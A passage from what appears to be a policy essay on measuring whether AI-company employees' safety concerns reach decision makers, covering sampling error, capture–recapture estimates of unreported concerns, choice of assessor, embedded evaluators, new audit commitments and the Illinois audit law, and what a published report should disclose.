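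Even a range of 55% to 82% is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 40 concerns as independent. Concerns about the same decision often pass through the same people, so they tend to reach decision makers together or get stuck together. If the 40 concerns therefore carry only as much information as 24 independent ones, the range widens to about 50% to 84%. Sampling more decisions narrows the range more than adding concerns about the same decisions.

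Year-on-year comparisons need the same caution. If 34 of 40 concerns reach decision makers the following year, the rate will have risen from 70% to 85%. But with samples this small, a change at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had improved, and more often if the concerns are clustered.

### Estimating the concerns that nobody found

The 70% also leaves out concerns that never entered the files. Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish, can give a rough idea of how many there are. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. The share of marked fish in a later catch indicates what share of the whole population they marked.

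In an assessment, the survey and the file review are the two catches. Suppose the survey finds 50 concerns, the file review finds 40, and 20 appear in both. The survey found half of the concerns in the files (20 of 40). If it also found half of all concerns, there must be 100:

$$\hat N = \frac{50 \times 40}{20} = 100$$

The two sources together contain 70 different concerns (50 + 40 − 20), so about 30 of the estimated 100 are in neither. Chance alone gives that estimate a 95% range of roughly 75 to 120.

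A more serious problem is that the two sources overlap too much. People who put their concerns in writing are probably also more willing to describe them in a survey, and people who are afraid to do one may be afraid to do the other. In the table, the true total is 150 concerns, 90 of which staff never wrote down.

| | True number | In file review | In survey | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff wrote it down | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
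| Staff never wrote it down | 90 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

The assessor sees only the last three totals, which are the same as before, and again estimates 100, which is 50 too few. The survey found half of the written concerns but only 22% of the unwritten ones, and the assessor could not see this difference. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum.

The method can work with only one good source. If the survey had found written and unwritten concerns at the same rate, the estimate would have been right on average, even though the files contained no unwritten ones. An assessor with extra money should spend it on persuading quiet people to answer the survey rather than on searching more files.

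Errors can also make the estimate too high. If the assessor fails to match 5 of the 20 shared concerns because they are worded differently in each source, the overlap drops to 15 and the estimate rises to 133. Staff who filed a report may also skip the survey because they think they have done their part, which would also inflate the estimate.

Researchers have used this method on workplace injuries, which employers and workers also under-report. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, matched the official American survey for Michigan with other records, including workers' compensation claims. They concluded that the survey missed 61% of the state's work-related injuries and illnesses, and up to 68% once they used capture–recapture to estimate the cases missing from every source. Injuries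 are easier to match than concerns, because injury records usually give a name, a date and the type of injury.

The reach rate depends heavily on the estimated total number of concerns. The file review found 28 concerns that reached the decision maker. Suppose that, of the 30 concerns found only by the survey, staff told nobody about 20, and 2 of the other 10 reached the decision maker, bringing the known total to 30. The assessor also asked the decision makers what they had heard, so it is plausible that none of the undiscovered concerns reached them. In that case, the reach rate is 30% if there were 100 concerns in total and 20% if there were 150. A company that published only its file review result would report 70%.

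### Who could run it

| Who | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Knows the systems and can start at once | Is assessing itself, and staff may fear it |
| Board committee | Can order changes | Gets much of its information from management |
| Outside auditor | Staff may speak more freely | Depends on the company for access and payment |
| Regulator | May be able to demand access | May lack expertise or independence |

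Management could do the parts that take little effort well, such as checking after each release when each warning arrived. It is the wrong choice for the survey and interviews, because managers control promotions and would be asking staff whether they are afraid of management.

A board committee has more authority, but it also decides some questions itself, such as changes to the safety policy. In those cases, it would be assessing whether its own members listened.

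Of those on the list, only a regulator could require a company to take part, but staff also have to trust it. In the United States, the obvious federal candidate would be the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to the White House, and this arrangement has raised concerns about its independence, so an engineer might reasonably wonder who else would read what she told it.

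The best arrangement is probably for a board committee to hire an outside auditor and have the auditor report directly to it. A multi-year contract that management can't end on its own would make the auditor less dependent on pleasing executives. Findings about the committee itself should go to the whole board.

### What embedded evaluators could add

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous, because internal systems change too fast for occasional visits. A permanent evaluator may also hear safety concerns that people wouldn't raise in a formal interview in the first week but might mention over lunch after three months. Over time, though, the evaluator may come to see things as the company does. One remedy they suggest is to have the evaluator's colleagues outside the company review the findings periodically.

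However, their recommended minimum covers only the monitoring of AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. They recommend checking whether flags are "escalated and reviewed appropriately", but these flags are warnings that monitoring software produces about AI agents. In an appendix, they list a possible extension to how staff make, escalate and document decisions. A company could therefore host an assessment that meets the recommended minimum without finding out whether its engineers' warnings reach decision makers.

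Charnock and colleagues describe an escalation path that runs from a senior safety employee to the board and then to government. It would be useful if an assessor learned of a live danger in an interview. The senior employee would be formally accountable for the response, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this person may have reasons to play down bad news, and that it is hard to define when a matter is serious enough to go further. If internal routes fail, a government body could receive a largely unredacted account, though they expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. The assessor should agree on these routes before the first interview, because a warning about next week's release can't wait for the final report.

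METR's pilots are useful here only as precedents for access. At Anthropic, one METR employee worked on site for three weeks. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site and spent six, but they could not query the model involved in the incident. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and the AI tools for the analysis cost roughly $400,000. Anthropic's chief executive has since promised evaluators ongoing access, and OpenAI's has promised employee-like access. These promises may not cover private conversations with staff about their bosses, so an assessor would have to negotiate that separately.

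### Whether the new audits cover escalation

Besides hiring auditors, each of the six companies in the White House accord is to set up its own team for monitoring model safety by the end of December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By then, each is also to announce how it will introduce controls that monitor models' alignment and prevent unexpected access to computer systems. The companies only "aim" to hold board reviews in January, so that commitment is less firm.

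None of these commitments mentions staff concerns or how they reach decision makers. An auditor could still look into this, since it is hard to judge safety controls without asking whether anyone has warned that they don't work. But the companies haven't promised to allow it and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", and the company must publish the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

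The act also requires an anonymous reporting channel much like California's. But the mandatory audit covers only compliance with the section on safety frameworks, and the channel is in a different section. Lawyers writing for WSGR Data Advisor likewise describe the audit as covering the framework requirements. Failure to provide the channel is not among the violations that carry a civil penalty under the act.

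An audit could still cover escalation indirectly. A company's framework must describe its internal governance practices and how it reviews risk assessments before deploying a model, and the auditor must assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. The company must also follow its own framework. If the framework required every serious staff concern to reach the safety lead before a release, the auditor would have to check whether that happened, and a first violation could cost up to $1 million. However, a company can avoid this check by leaving the rule out. Even a thorough auditor may see only documents, because the act guarantees access to materials but doesn't mention interviews with staff.

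### What a public report should state

A reader outside the company can't repeat the assessment, so the published report has to contain enough to judge how far to trust it. At a minimum, it should state:

- who ran the assessment, who paid, and what the company refused to show
- how many decisions were on the list, and who drew the sample
- what counted as a concern, and who had to receive it by when
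- the counts behind each rate, with a range, separately for serious and minor concerns
- what share of staff answered the survey, and the estimated number of concerns in neither source
- what the warnings lost on the way up
- which earlier recommendations the company has not carried out

The assessment needs a separate rule for redactions. Charnock and colleagues propose that a company may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and that evaluators should state whether any removal affects their conclusions.

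METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how participating companies could affect what was published. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and none had a right to approve the report. But any participant could have left silently before approving the use of its information, and readers would not have known if a fifth company had done so. METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such choices. In an assessment of a single company, a silent exit would keep a bad result from being published. To prevent this, the company could announce the assessment and its publication date on the first day.

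Some results should make a reader suspicious even if the methods look sound. A reach rate close to 100% would mean that almost nobody kept a serious concern to themselves, which research on silence at work suggests would be very unusual. Perfect agreement between sources is also suspicious. If the files contain 40 concerns and the survey finds exactly the same 40, capture–recapture estimates a total of 40, with none missing, but it is more likely that staff told the assessor only what the company already knew.

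Readers should also be wary if every executive explains a concern in nearly the same words, which suggests that someone prepared them. They should be wary, too, if the report gives a transmission rate but no figure for concerns that staff never voiced. If the company chose which decisions to examine, the figures may be accurate for those decisions, but readers can learn little from them about the others. An assessor who could choose freely would normally find at least one warning that arrived too late, and should be able to describe what happened to it without identifying who gave it.
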